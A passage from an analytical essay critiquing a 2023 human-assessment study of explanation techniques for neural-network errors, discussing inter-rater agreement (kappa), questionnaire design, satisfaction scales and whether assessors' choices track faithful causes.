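| Digits: LIME | 22% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Reviews: Integrated Gradients | 66% | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Reviews: feature maps | 39% | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
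| Reviews: LIME | 32% | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

All six values are low. Moons and Vandervieren also give a formula that pools the techniques into one figure per survey, 0.08 for digits and 0.11 for reviews. Knowing which image or review an assessor saw does little to help predict whether they accepted a given explanation.

LIME on digits is the extreme case, with counts that range from 2 to 10 across the images and a standard deviation of 2.6. If every assessor had ticked LIME at random 22% of the time, the standard deviation would have been about 2.2. The variation in counts is therefore weak evidence that LIME explained some of these digits better than others.

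These figures also cast doubt on Zohdinasab and colleagues' conclusion that explanations of reviews "find more consensus". They infer this because more than half of the assessors chose the same explanation on eight reviews but on only two digits. Yet pairs of assessors agreed slightly less often about the reviews than about the digits, and the pooled kappas are about equally low. The majorities mainly reflect how popular Integrated Gradients was. A technique that two thirds of people accept will usually win a majority, even if different people accept it each time.

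Counting only majorities in favour also ignores agreement to reject an explanation. On digit question 9, 28 of the 29 assessors left Integrated Gradients unticked, so 93% of pairs of assessors agreed about it, far more than on question 2. Kappa counts such joint rejections fully as agreement. Moons and Vandervieren call this a philosophical premise that each user of the formula should consider. The premise is reasonable here but imperfect, because an unticked box may mean that the explanation made no sense or only that the assessor preferred another one.

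### How a ranking can be stable when individuals disagree

The review survey can establish a lead for Integrated Gradients even though its assessors agreed so little. Kappa is high only when assessors accept a technique on some questions, reject it on others, and agree on which. Suppose that on every review 13 of 19 assessors chose Integrated Gradients and 7 chose the feature map. The ranking would be the same on every question, yet kappa for Integrated Gradients would be −0.06, because its popularity would not vary between questions.

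The reverse happens in the digit survey, where Integrated Gradients has the highest kappa of the six techniques because its counts range from 1 to 23, so the assessors must have been responding to something in the images. The same variation widens the interval for its average lead. Kappa is therefore a poor guide to whether a ranking will hold, and in these two surveys the technique with the highest kappa has an uncertain rank.

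Averaging also helps explain how rankings can be reliable when assessors disagree. One person's verdict depends on their taste, attention and guesswork as well as on the quality of the explanation. Much of this individual variation cancels out over many people and items. Steen and Markert studied judgements from 60 people per task, who rated the coherence or repetitiveness of summaries from five sources. Agreement on single summaries was only 0.18 to 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. But when they repeatedly split the judgements into halves with no people or documents in common, the average scores of the five sources correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 between the halves.

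Assessors of explanations can also disagree on scores but largely agree on how systems rank. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) describes a system that explains why a news claim is true or false. Five assessors rated explanations from several systems for 30 claims on five-point scales. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when assessors agree perfectly, was 0.36 for how misleading an explanation was, and between 0.10 and 0.13 for its informativeness, soundness and readability. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the systems in the same order, was between 0.64 and 0.79.

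The paper presents this as support for its human evaluation, and it does support the overall order. But the comparison was fairly easy, because one system produced disconnected sentences copied from news reports and another was given the correct verdicts before it wrote its explanations. People can agree on the best and worst systems without agreeing on the ones in between. Ranking three techniques with similar counts, as in the digit survey, is a harder test.

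Liedeker and colleagues also found low agreement between individuals. Averages of about 24 ratings per explanation were more reliable, but still only modestly reliable. The coefficients in these studies aren't directly comparable with the kappas above, because five-point ratings and yes-or-no choices produce disagreement in different ways. Still, the 2023 assessors don't look unusual, since low agreement about single explanations seems to be normal when people give an overall impression.

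Averaging over assessors can't remove variation between questions. With a thousand assessors, the count for each digit would be nearly exact, but the study would still have only ten digits. A more reliable ranking would need more images.

### Rare choices and the kappa paradox

Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. If two raters each give a certain verdict only 5% of the time, they will agree in about 90% of cases by chance. That leaves little room to do better than chance, so a few disagreements can bring kappa down to zero or below.

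Two recent papers report low kappa despite high agreement. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates summaries of legal reasoning, raters gave exactly the same score for the form of a summary in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.00 for both. The zero for the second attribute must be a convention, because kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero) when every rating is identical.

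A rarely used category can still have a high kappa. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three judges assigned 249 failed pieces of work to categories of error, and could choose several categories for each. One category appeared in only 4.7% of judgements but reached a kappa of 0.88, the highest of the six, because the judges nearly always used it on the same items. Another appeared in 3.1% and reached 0.55. Kappa is more sensitive for rare categories because each disagreement lowers it more.

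The paradox can't explain the low values in the 2023 surveys. Assessors chose even the least popular technique in 22% of answers, and chance agreement never exceeded 0.66. Assessors who consistently picked the same images could have reached a high kappa at those rates.

Agreement would look much higher under Gwet's AC1, which the paper on geospatial models reports alongside kappa. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, as $2p(1-p)$ for a yes-or-no choice with selection rate $p$. For LIME on digits, this estimate is 0.34 instead of kappa's 0.66, and the coefficient becomes 0.48 instead of 0.01.

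Moons and Vandervieren summarise the dispute behind this gap. Gwet objects that kappa's chance term is calculated as if people had made all the ratings at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the items hardly differ. Kappa seems the more relevant of the two for the choice counts, because the survey was meant to find out which explanations make sense, and a value of 0.48 for LIME mostly reflects that most people left its box unticked on every image.

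### Noise or real differences between people

Low agreement has several possible causes, which call for different responses. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), a review of how researchers evaluate programs that write text, lists human error, inadequate guidelines and ambiguity in the material. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) adds that there may be no reliable difference between the outputs for people to notice. It also warns that maximising agreement may be the wrong goal, because language leaves room for legitimate differences.

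Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make that last point about explanations in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They argue that evaluations of plausibility should record who is judging and allow for several valid answers, instead of measuring everything against one standard. A medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor sees a mistake in it. People with different backgrounds and values may give different labels when judging hate speech, and different reasons for those labels. The paper is about explanations that language models write about their own outputs, but its argument about assessors applies just as well to heatmaps.

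*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) reports differences of this sort in a survey similar to the 2023 one. The 148 participants saw explanations of how a network recognised animals in photographs and could choose up to two as the best, without knowing which technique had produced them. ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with learned examples, received 1,045 points. ACE, which looks for recurring visual concepts, received 763, and RISE, which masks random parts of the image, received 643.

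The overall order varied by animal and by respondents' experience. ProtoPNet won for most of the animals, but ACE won for the bison and almost tied for the elephant. Respondents with experience of explanation techniques favoured ProtoPNet, whereas those without it preferred ACE. If that difference is genuine, the ranking depends partly on whom the researchers recruited, and recruiting more of the same people would not change that. But it could be due to chance, because the researchers examined several personal characteristics and only experience showed a clear difference. The choices were at least not arbitrary. For instance, people's scores for ACE on elephants correlated with whether they had named the trunk as an important feature.

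The 2023 counts don't show which kind of disagreement they contain. On digit question 4, for example, all three explanations had some support, but nearly half of the assessors chose none. People with different knowledge of neural networks may have consistently seen different things in that image, or many assessors may have been unsure and would have answered differently a week later. To tell these apart, researchers would need to ask some questions twice and relate the answers to the assessors' backgrounds. Averaging reduces the noise from unstable answers, but a single average also hides stable differences between groups, which are themselves a finding.

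The wording of the question may also cause disagreement. "Makes sense" could mean that the heatmap is easy to read, that the highlighted stroke would fool a person, or that it probably fooled the network. Assessors who interpret the phrase differently will disagree even if each is careful and consistent. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), three experts answered five to nine yes-or-no questions about each explanation instead of giving an overall impression. After a one-hour workshop to discuss the criteria and some sample cases, they reached a kappa of 0.71 on 48 explanations. Some of that agreement must come from the workshop, and people who share criteria can also share a mistake about what caused the output. But the contrast with 0.19 suggests that much of the disagreement in surveys like the 2023 one comes from how researchers ask the question.

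## How does the questionnaire shape the result?

In both 2023 surveys, assessors read that the computer had made a mistake and then had to "select a possible explanation for such a mistake". Zohdinasab and colleagues added in brackets that assessors could select several explanations if they made sense, or none if they did not. The counts depend on this wording, as well as on the format of the explanations, the way people answer and the choice of assessors.

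### A "possible" explanation

An explanation only has to be possible for an assessor to tick it. An assessor may think that the nearly closed loop probably caused the mistake and that the tilt of the digit just might have. The assessor can tick both, and both ticks count equally.

The paper also describes the task in stronger terms. It variously has the assessors judging whether explanations "effectively indicate the cause" of the misbehaviour, whether they give meaningful information about it, and, in the abstract, whether they are useful. But an explanation can be possible without meeting any of these standards. Thin strokes, for instance, are a possible reason for misreading almost any digit. The abstract's figure of 28% of cases without a useful explanation may be too low, because assessors may have ticked some explanations that were possible but useless.

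The digit question also described the computer's wrong answer only as "another digit", while the review question named the wrong output. Unless the picture beside the digit question showed the network's answer, assessors had to guess it. A heatmap that marks the loop is convincing if that answer was 9, but much less so if it was 3. Some assessors may have imagined whichever digit made a heatmap fit, which would raise the counts. Others may not have thought of such a digit and so chose "none". This difference between the surveys could also help explain why "none" was so much more common for digits than for reviews.

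### Three techniques in different formats

The digit survey showed each technique in its own format. Integrated Gradients marked individual pixels, LIME marked larger patches, and the feature map was a row of three values. An assessor who ticked Integrated Gradients may have found its explanation of the mistake believable, or may have found a fine-grained picture easier to read. The counts can't distinguish between these reasons, because the survey never showed a technique in another's format.

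The questionnaire probably put the feature map at the greatest disadvantage, because it showed assessors only the values. The orientation value is the slope of a line through the digit, which means little to someone who doesn't know what slope is normal for a 5. A full feature map provides that context. The review features were easier to understand, since anyone can compare the number of negative words with the number of positive ones.

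One comparison largely avoids differences in format. For reviews, both Integrated Gradients and LIME appeared as bar charts of up to ten words, and assessors chose Integrated Gradients 125 times and LIME 60 times. This gap, the largest between any two techniques in either survey, is therefore more likely to reflect which words the techniques picked out.

### Ticking, ranking, matching and rating

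The answer format of a survey question affects how many options people endorse. In *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) made 16 comparisons between ticking all the options that apply and answering yes or no to each one. People endorsed more options in the yes-or-no format in every comparison. They also took longer, which suggests that they considered the options more carefully. If the 2023 assessors had answered yes or no for each explanation, all the match-with-human rates would probably have been higher, though not necessarily by the same amount.

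A ranking makes people compare every option. In *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026), 20 people ranked four heatmaps of the same image from most to least helpful for understanding the model's prediction. Each person did this for four images, giving 80 rankings.

| Technique | Share of first places | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
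| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP with rectangular regions | 6% | 3.24 |

If the researchers had asked only for a favourite, Grad-CAM would have looked more than three times as popular as LIME. But the two methods' average ranks were close, because people often placed LIME second or third.

Ratings record how strongly people feel about each explanation. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning*, the confidence ratings put LIME only 0.2 points ahead of SHAP on a five-point scale. A forced choice between the two could produce a large majority for LIME if nearly everyone slightly preferred it. But ratings are hard to compare between people, because one person may give a 4 where another with the same opinion gives a 3.

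A questionnaire can also ask questions that have a correct answer. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) tested explanations made of visual concepts, such as a yellow beak, in *ConEx*. Fifty-eight people saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five concepts, each represented by sample images. They were right 72% of the time for ConEx, 58% for ACE and 34% for a third technique, MCD, where guessing would give 20%. Elisha and colleagues call this understandability, but the 2023 surveys used that name for a different measure. A correct match shows that people can recognise a concept, but not whether they find it a believable reason for the output.

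The second and third places in that study also depended on the measure. ACE did better than MCD on matching, but participants could recognise 62% of MCD's concepts and only 50% of ACE's, though the difference in recognition could be due to chance.

| Format | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tick any number | Zohdinasab and colleagues | Whether assessors rejected an unticked option or merely liked another more |
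| Choose up to two as the best | Stefanowski | How close the other options came |
| Choose one, both or neither | *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* | Why people chose neither |
| Rank all | Rashid and colleagues | Whether even the winner was any good |
| Rate each | The technical-debt study | Whether people use the scale in the same way |
| Find the correct match | Elisha and colleagues | Whether people find the explanation believable |

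### The order of the options

The order of the options can also affect people's answers. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, studied a question that asked people to choose the most important qualities for a child from a printed list. People were more likely to choose a quality when it came near the top.

Zohdinasab and colleagues ran their surveys on Qualtrics, which can shuffle options automatically, but they don't mention using that function. Their table of results lists the feature map first, Integrated Gradients second and LIME third. If the assessors saw the same order, that order would have favoured feature maps, so it can't explain why Integrated Gradients beat them, but it may have contributed to LIME's last place in both surveys.

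People may also answer differently as they tire. The table of results shows little sign of this, assuming the questions appeared in numbered order. Assessors chose "none" more often on the last five questions about digits than on the first five (62 times compared with 46), but less often on the last five about reviews (10 compared with 15).

### What "none" adds and what it could mean

A "none" option lets people reject every explanation. The study by Rashid and colleagues didn't offer one, so participants had to rank one of the four heatmaps first even if they found them all useless. In the digit survey, "none" was the most common answer, given more than a third of the time, and the survey would have missed these rejections without that option. Integrated Gradients received 87 of the 222 ticks (39%), but that share alone doesn't show how often assessors rejected every explanation.

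It is harder to establish why an assessor rejected the explanations. On digit question 9, more than half of the assessors chose "none". Some may have been unable to read the heatmaps or the feature values. Others may have understood them but doubted that the highlighted strokes would cause a mistake, or had in mind a cause that none of the techniques offered. Some may have seen an ordinary 5 and been unable to imagine any reason for the mistake. The paper mentions no "I can't tell" option, so people who were unsure probably chose "none" as well.

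If people chose "none" because they couldn't read the heatmap, a clearer display might help. If they could read it but found the highlighted region absurd, the technique may have failed, or it may have accurately described an absurd network. A short follow-up question to everyone who chose "none" would have distinguished most of these cases.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Instead of relying on one question, researchers can ask several about the same explanation and add up the answers, so that one ambiguous phrase matters less. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, proposed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale for this purpose. Users rate their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5:

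1. From the explanation, they understand how the system works.
2. The explanation is satisfying.
3. It has sufficient detail.
4. It seems complete.
5. It tells them how to use the system.
6. It is useful to their goals.
7. It shows them how accurate the system is.
8. It lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to.

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system, and they recommend measuring separately what users actually understand and how well they perform. Their satisfaction scale is meant for people who have already worked with a system. Several of its statements, such as the one about how to use the system, hardly apply to a heatmap of a single misread digit.

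Hoffman and colleagues conclude from two tests that the scale "is valid". In the first, 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers judged whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Hoffman's team counted "essential" and "useful" together and converted the result to a ratio from −1 to 1, where anything above zero means more than half approved. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates. The team cites 0.50 as the usual minimum but considered these averages reasonably high agreement. It dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many reviewers found it confusing.

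The paper also reports a high Cronbach's alpha, 0.86, for the answers to the statements, but doesn't say whose answers these were. The only respondents it has described by that point are the 35 reviewers, who judged the statements rather than an explanation.

In the second test, eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control and hurricane forecasting. Experts had written the good explanations. Hoffman and colleagues had written the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. Hoffman and colleagues describe the difference as large but only marginally significant (p < 0.08).

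Two of the printed figures are inconsistent with other reported details. The test statistic of 0.455 would give a p-value of about 0.5, while 4.55 would give about 0.08, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The average of 42.75 is higher than 40, the maximum for eight statements rated up to 5, so the raters presumably used a longer version of the scale.

The scale is a reasonable first draft, but even with these corrections, the test provides too little evidence to call it valid. Eight people could tell good explanations from deliberately bad ones, which is much easier than telling apart two competent techniques. Hoffman and colleagues call this discriminant validity, but they didn't test whether the scale can be distinguished from measures of trust or of how much people like the system, and one of the scale's statements is about trust.

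### A scale built with factor analysis

*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025), by Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, criticises earlier scales for taking a "quick and dirty" approach to explanation quality. It names three, including the System Causability Scale. It does not name the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, but much of the criticism applies to that scale too, since Hoffman and colleagues report no factor analysis of its eight statements.

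Factor analysis starts from the correlations between people's answers to different statements. If people who agree with one statement tend to agree with certain others, the analysis treats those statements as reflecting one underlying variable, called a factor. An exploratory analysis looks for such groups of statements, and a confirmatory analysis checks whether the same groups fit new data.

Rossberg and colleagues drafted statements based on earlier research and revised them after interviews with six experts, two small focus groups of laypeople and a pilot study with 89 participants. Then 1,440 people each rated three of nine data features used in medicine, lending and hiring, such as body mass index and credit score. The team used data from half of these participants for the exploratory analysis and from the other half for the confirmatory analysis.

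The final scale has eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones. In both versions the statements form two factors: whether people understand what a feature means and how it is measured, and whether they think it is a sensible basis for the prediction. A single factor fitted much worse. For numerical features, an index of fit that should be at least 0.90 fell from 0.989 with two factors to 0.865 with one. Another index was 0.092, above the limit of 0.08 that Rossberg and colleagues had set, which they attribute to the small size of the model and the type of data.

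The main analysis treated three ratings from the same person as independent, the same mistake that makes choice counts look more precise than they are. But the factors hardly changed when the team repeated the analysis 500 times with one randomly chosen rating per person.

This is far stronger evidence than eight raters can provide, but it shows how the statements group together, not whether the name of a factor fits. One statement in the second factor is "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome", which seems to measure approval more than understanding. A person can understand why a lender uses a credit score and still think it unfair. Rossberg and colleagues had rejected a focus group's suggestion to ask about fairness and bias because they considered these topics unrelated to understanding.

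The scale also can't replace choice counts. It measures how well people believe they understand a feature before anyone has built a model, so it can't rank explanations of a mistake. It could still have helped with the 2023 feature maps, because one of its statements is about whether people can easily tell if a value is high or low. Low scores for orientation on that statement would have shown that assessors were rejecting a number they couldn't read.

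### Colours and cleaner heatmaps

*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) divides understanding an explanation into three stages: perceiving its parts, making sense of what they show, and connecting that to the model's behaviour. An explanation can fail at the first stage for reasons unrelated to its content.

In one study, 455 people saw 16 images with heatmaps and judged whether the network had classified each image correctly. The heatmaps came in three colour schemes, including Cividis, which its designers made for people with colour-vision deficiency. Accuracy was 51.4%, close to guessing, and didn't differ noticeably between colour schemes. The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment felt less confident and found the task harder than the others did. Surprisingly, the gap between the two groups was larger with Cividis than with an ordinary blue, white and red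 scheme.

Labarta and colleagues conclude that colour affects people's experience of an explanation but not their performance. The conclusion about experience is less secure than they suggest, because their significance tests compare people with and without an impairment within each colour scheme but never compare the schemes with each other. Some of the p-values also don't match the reported group sizes. With groups of 377 and 78 people, the gap in confidence under Cividis would give a p-value far smaller than the reported 0.0016, so that comparison probably used many fewer people. The study does show that heatmaps take some users more effort. In the 2023 paper's example heatmaps, darker red marks a larger contribution, so an assessor with poor colour vision might have struggled with the heatmaps but not with the feature values.

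A cleaner heatmap can also look more trustworthy. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi trained networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs, and added a step that smooths the networks' internal signals. In a study with 65 people, participants rated the smoothed heatmaps as more sufficient and trustworthy. But the training had also changed the networks. On one set of photographs, the smoothed network classified 66.6% of the images correctly, compared with 70.8% for a network with the same training but no smoothing, and 96.3% for an ordinary one. High ratings for a heatmap therefore don't show that the network behind it deserves trust.

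### When to reveal the model's answer

People judge an explanation differently once they know what it is supposed to explain. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), by Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 200 participants saw heatmaps without knowing which object each was meant to show. For each heatmap, they said which class the model was focusing on and rated their confidence. They then learned the correct class and rated their trust in the explanation. The team's technique for removing misleading highlights improved accuracy, confidence and trust.

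The revealed answer could affect the trust ratings but not the confidence ratings. Someone who has just learned that they guessed correctly has a reason to trust the heatmap, and someone who guessed wrongly may blame it. The two ratings would therefore need different interpretations even if the questions had the same wording.

The 2023 assessors knew from the start that the network had made a mistake, and for reviews they also knew which mistake. They could therefore search each explanation for something that fitted what they knew. In a stricter version, assessors would first see the heatmap and guess which digit the network had predicted. They would then learn the answer and judge whether the explanation made sense. If few people could name the digit beforehand but many accepted the explanation afterwards, hindsight would account for much of its appeal.

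### Who should judge?

Zohdinasab and colleagues chose software-engineering researchers to ensure the quality of the answers, and the abstract calls these participants experts. The paper doesn't report their experience with neural networks or explanation techniques. Almost anyone can read a handwritten 5, so the relevant expertise is knowing how networks fail. Someone who knows that networks often rely on odd cues might accept a strange-looking heatmap that a layperson would reject. In Stefanowski's survey, preferences varied with experience of explanation techniques, which suggests that such experience can change a ranking.

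Asking people about their experience is useful, but their answers don't guarantee skill. In the colour study, 58% of the participants described their experience with explainable AI as intermediate or advanced, yet the group as a whole did little better than chance, though the task may have been too hard for anyone.

The best choice of assessors depends on the claim. Hoffman and colleagues offer two nearly identical questionnaires. Independent researchers use a checklist to judge whether an explanation is good in itself, while users who have worked with the system fill in a satisfaction scale. The 2023 assessors were closer to the independent researchers, since they judged mistakes by classifiers they had not used. Zohdinasab and colleagues expect practitioners such as software testers to use these explanations. A tester who has to find out why a network keeps failing may want something quite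 different from a researcher who has a week to assess ten pictures.

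## Do assessors pick what actually caused the output?

A tester reads an explanation to learn what led the network to its answer. The 2023 assessors couldn't see that, so the 23 people who ticked the heatmap marking the loop were reporting only that a loop is a believable reason to misread a 5. Asking another hundred assessors wouldn't show whether the loop misled this network.

Ticks could still be indirect evidence about causes, if people tend to tick faithful explanations more often than unfaithful ones. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

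$$\frac{P(F \mid T)}{P(U \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid F)}{P(T \mid U)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(U)}$$

Here $F$ means that the explanation is faithful, $U$ that it is unfaithful, and $T$ that an assessor ticks it. Faithfulness comes in degrees, so using two categories is a simplification. Suppose an explanation is as likely to be faithful as not. If assessors tick 60% of faithful explanations and 30% of unfaithful ones, a tick raises the probability of faithfulness from one half to two thirds. If they tick both kinds equally often, the probability stays at one half. If networks often fail for reasons that look absurd to people, assessors may tick faithful explanations less often than unfaithful ones, and a tick would then lower the probability of faithfulness.

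We can't tell from the 2023 surveys which of these cases applies, because nobody established which explanations were faithful. Finding out takes studies in which the researchers know what actually caused the output.

### Believable, faithful, both or neither

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained networks to recognise items of clothing that they had pasted onto photographs. In some training sets they added a coloured square in the upper-left corner, whose colour matched the type of clothing in up to 95% of the images. The networks learned to rely on the square. Heatmaps for such networks can illustrate all four combinations:

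| | People find it believable | People do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The heatmap marks the clothing, and the network relies on the clothing | The heatmap marks the square, and the network relies on the square |
| **Unfaithful** | The heatmap marks the clothing, but the network relies on the square | The heatmap marks a random patch of background that the network ignores |

A choice count separates the columns of this table, but a tester needs to separate the rows.

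In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed people all four combinations. They invented the explanations, drawing heatmaps by hand over images of butterflies and chest X-rays. They printed a faithfulness score beside each heatmap, either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). The participants, 22 doctors and 22 computer-science students, rated from −2 to 2 whether they would recommend each model.

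The analysis of the X-rays included only doctors who had diagnosed all four images correctly. When heatmaps had high faithfulness scores, these doctors rated the model about 1.8 points higher if the heatmap marked the medically relevant region than if it marked an irrelevant one. When the scores were low, the difference was 1.1 points. The faithfulness score had a smaller effect. A high score added 0.8 points for heatmaps that marked the relevant region, which was not significant after correction for 36 tests, and 0.1 points for heatmaps that marked an irrelevant one.

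Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on prior knowledge and laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The results support the claim about experts well. Support for the claim about laypeople is weak, since only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant. The participants could respond to faithfulness only because they saw a number for it beside the picture, which the 2023 assessors did not have.

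### Deleting "stupid"

On review question 8, 14 of the 19 assessors ticked the Integrated Gradients chart with the word "stupid" in it. The word is a believable cause of the network's negative classification because it is an insult.

Running the network on the full review, and again with "stupid" deleted, tests whether the mistake depended on that word. If the score for "negative" drops sharply or the label flips to positive, it did. If the score barely changes, the mistake didn't depend on the word, even if the word looks convincing on a chart.

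A small change wouldn't prove that the network ignored "stupid". The review contained more negative than positive words, and several of the negative words may each have been enough to produce the wrong label. Deleting one would then change little, because the others would still produce that label. A careful test, which needs no assessor, would also delete the suspect words in groups and compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of other words. It would then repeat this with neutral words in place of the deleted ones, in case the gaps affected the network.

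Feature maps need different treatment because their values come from the input alone. An assessor who ticks the word counts has to assume that the network responded to the balance of negative and positive words. This assumption can also be tested, by replacing "stupid" with another word from the same list of negative words, which leaves the count unchanged. If the label changes, the network was responding to more than the count.

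Zohdinasab and colleagues defend feature maps as explanations by arguing that the maps separate failing inputs well from others. This helps testers find more failures, but a feature can be correlated with failure without causing it. For example, thin digits might fail often because thin strokes tend to have gaps, and the network might be sensitive only to the gaps.

A heatmap computed from a network doesn't necessarily reflect what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and computed the heatmap again. If the new heatmap looks like the old one, the heatmap can't be showing anything the network learned. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) describes this check and a companion test that randomises the training data. According to Han and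 colleagues, the 2018 work found that gradient-based heatmaps are not always faithful.

The check can identify heatmaps that don't depend on the network's weights, but a heatmap that changes with the weights may still mark pixels that didn't cause the output.

### When "none" rejects the truth

Suppose a clothing network relies on the coloured square, and a heatmap correctly marks the square. An assessor who doesn't know about the training data sees a picture of a coat with the corner highlighted, and is asked whether this makes sense as a reason for the mistake. The assessor could reasonably answer "None", but would give the same answer if the network had ignored the corner and the heatmap were wrong.

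Assessors who answered "none" about digits may have rejected some faithful explanations, since the network may misread a digit for reasons no person would think of, such as a few faint pixels away from the main stroke. Zohdinasab and colleagues infer from the rejections that the field needs better explanation techniques. That follows only if the rejected explanations were unfaithful or unreadable. If some were faithful accounts of strange mistakes, assessors might reject even more explanations from a more faithful technique.

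The low rate of "none" for reviews is just as hard to interpret, because a chart with a few negative words will look like a fair reason for a "negative" label whether or not the network used those words.

### Finding causes in AI reasoning texts

Many language models now write out a step-by-step text before they answer, and readers often treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) is the most direct test of whether people can spot causes. It tested whether readers can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones.

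They established the right answers by experiment. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, each solved the same 15 school arithmetic problems, which gave 30 texts. For a given target sentence, the team removed one earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the next sentence again. In symbols, an earlier sentence $c$ counts as a cause when

$$M(q, S) \not\approx M(q, S \setminus \{c\})$$

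where $q$ is the problem, $S$ is the list of sentences before the target, and $M$ gives the sentence that the model writes next. The sign between the two sides means that the results differ in meaning. The models always chose their most probable next word, so chance played no part. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale, and the team used only clear cases, rated 2 or lower or 8 or higher. They checked 200 of its judgements by hand and found no errors.

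Each of the 50 questions showed a problem, the reasoning up to a target sentence, and four marked candidate sentences, exactly one of which was a cause of the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would have begun without the causal sentence. All 80 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as a first language. The best scorers earned a bonus.

Participants answered 29% of the 50 questions correctly, about two questions more than the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. Neither a scientific background nor familiarity with reasoning texts made a noticeable difference, and people who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right.

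The results on agreement matter most for choice counts. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, which is far more agreement than guessing would produce. The popular answer was right on only about 40% of those questions. (The abstract gives 42%, which can't be a share of 25 questions.) Guessing alone would get ten or more of the 25 right about 7% of the time. When the team lowered the threshold to 30% agreement, the popular answer was again right 40% of the time, so stronger agreement didn't make an answer more likely to be right. So a high kappa in a survey like the 2023 ones would not have shown that assessors had found the cause.

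### What the reasoning study assumes

One sample question concerns a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", but most readers would probably trace the target sentence to the earlier one that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

This follows from the definition. The 60 metres also appear in the problem itself, so the model can still find the number without the restatement. Removing one sentence at a time misses any cause that other text can replace, and deleting "stupid" might miss one for the same reason. No other text replaced the remark about going step by step, and the model continued differently without it.

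A second difficulty is that the model may rewrite a sentence after it is removed. In another sample question, a forced restart interrupts a download, and the target sentence asks whether all the progress is lost. Participants mostly chose the sentence that describes the restart. The correct answer was "First, let me break down the problem into parts." But when the team removed that sentence, the model wrote nearly the same one, "Let me break it down step by step", and continued. The original target might have followed soon after, and the method would still count it as changed. Levy and colleagues knew that a model will rewrite a sentence removed from directly before the target, and they excluded that case. Their examples suggest that the same happens when the removed sentence is further back.

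So the study shows convincingly that people can't predict what happens when one sentence is removed. It is weaker evidence that they misjudge where the model got its information. In fairness to Levy and colleagues, the instructions explained the task in terms of removal, and the hint in the download question nearly gave away the answer, yet most participants still chose the sentence that made the better story.

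The problems were also easy, and both models solved all of them. Most of the sample targets come from early passages that restate the question or plan the work. On a hard problem, later steps may depend on earlier results in ways that readers can follow more easily. Levy and colleagues expect their findings to hold in other domains but haven't tested this.

The 29% also averages two very different scores, 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The first is well above chance, but the second is about five standard errors below it (calculated across participants), so people were reliably drawn to wrong answers on those questions. Levy and colleagues report the gap between the models as highly significant, but their analysis allows for differences between participants, not between questions. With only about 25 questions per model, a few misleading ones could account for much of the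 gap. More participants would not have solved this problem, just as they would not have made up for the use of only ten digits in the 2023 survey.

People in this study looked for causes in a text, whereas the 2023 assessors judged finished explanations. Recognising a good explanation may be easier than finding a cause unaided. The study is still relevant to the assessors because it shows that many people can agree on a cause and be wrong, and nobody would have known they were wrong without the experiment.

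### Ratings of false heatmaps

An older experiment tested whether people mark down explanations that are false by construction. Chu and colleagues showed 1,058 online workers photographs of faces and asked them to guess each person's age. Most also saw a model's prediction, and some saw a heatmap that supposedly explained it. The model was always the same, but the heatmaps came from three sources, and each worker who saw heatmaps saw only one kind.

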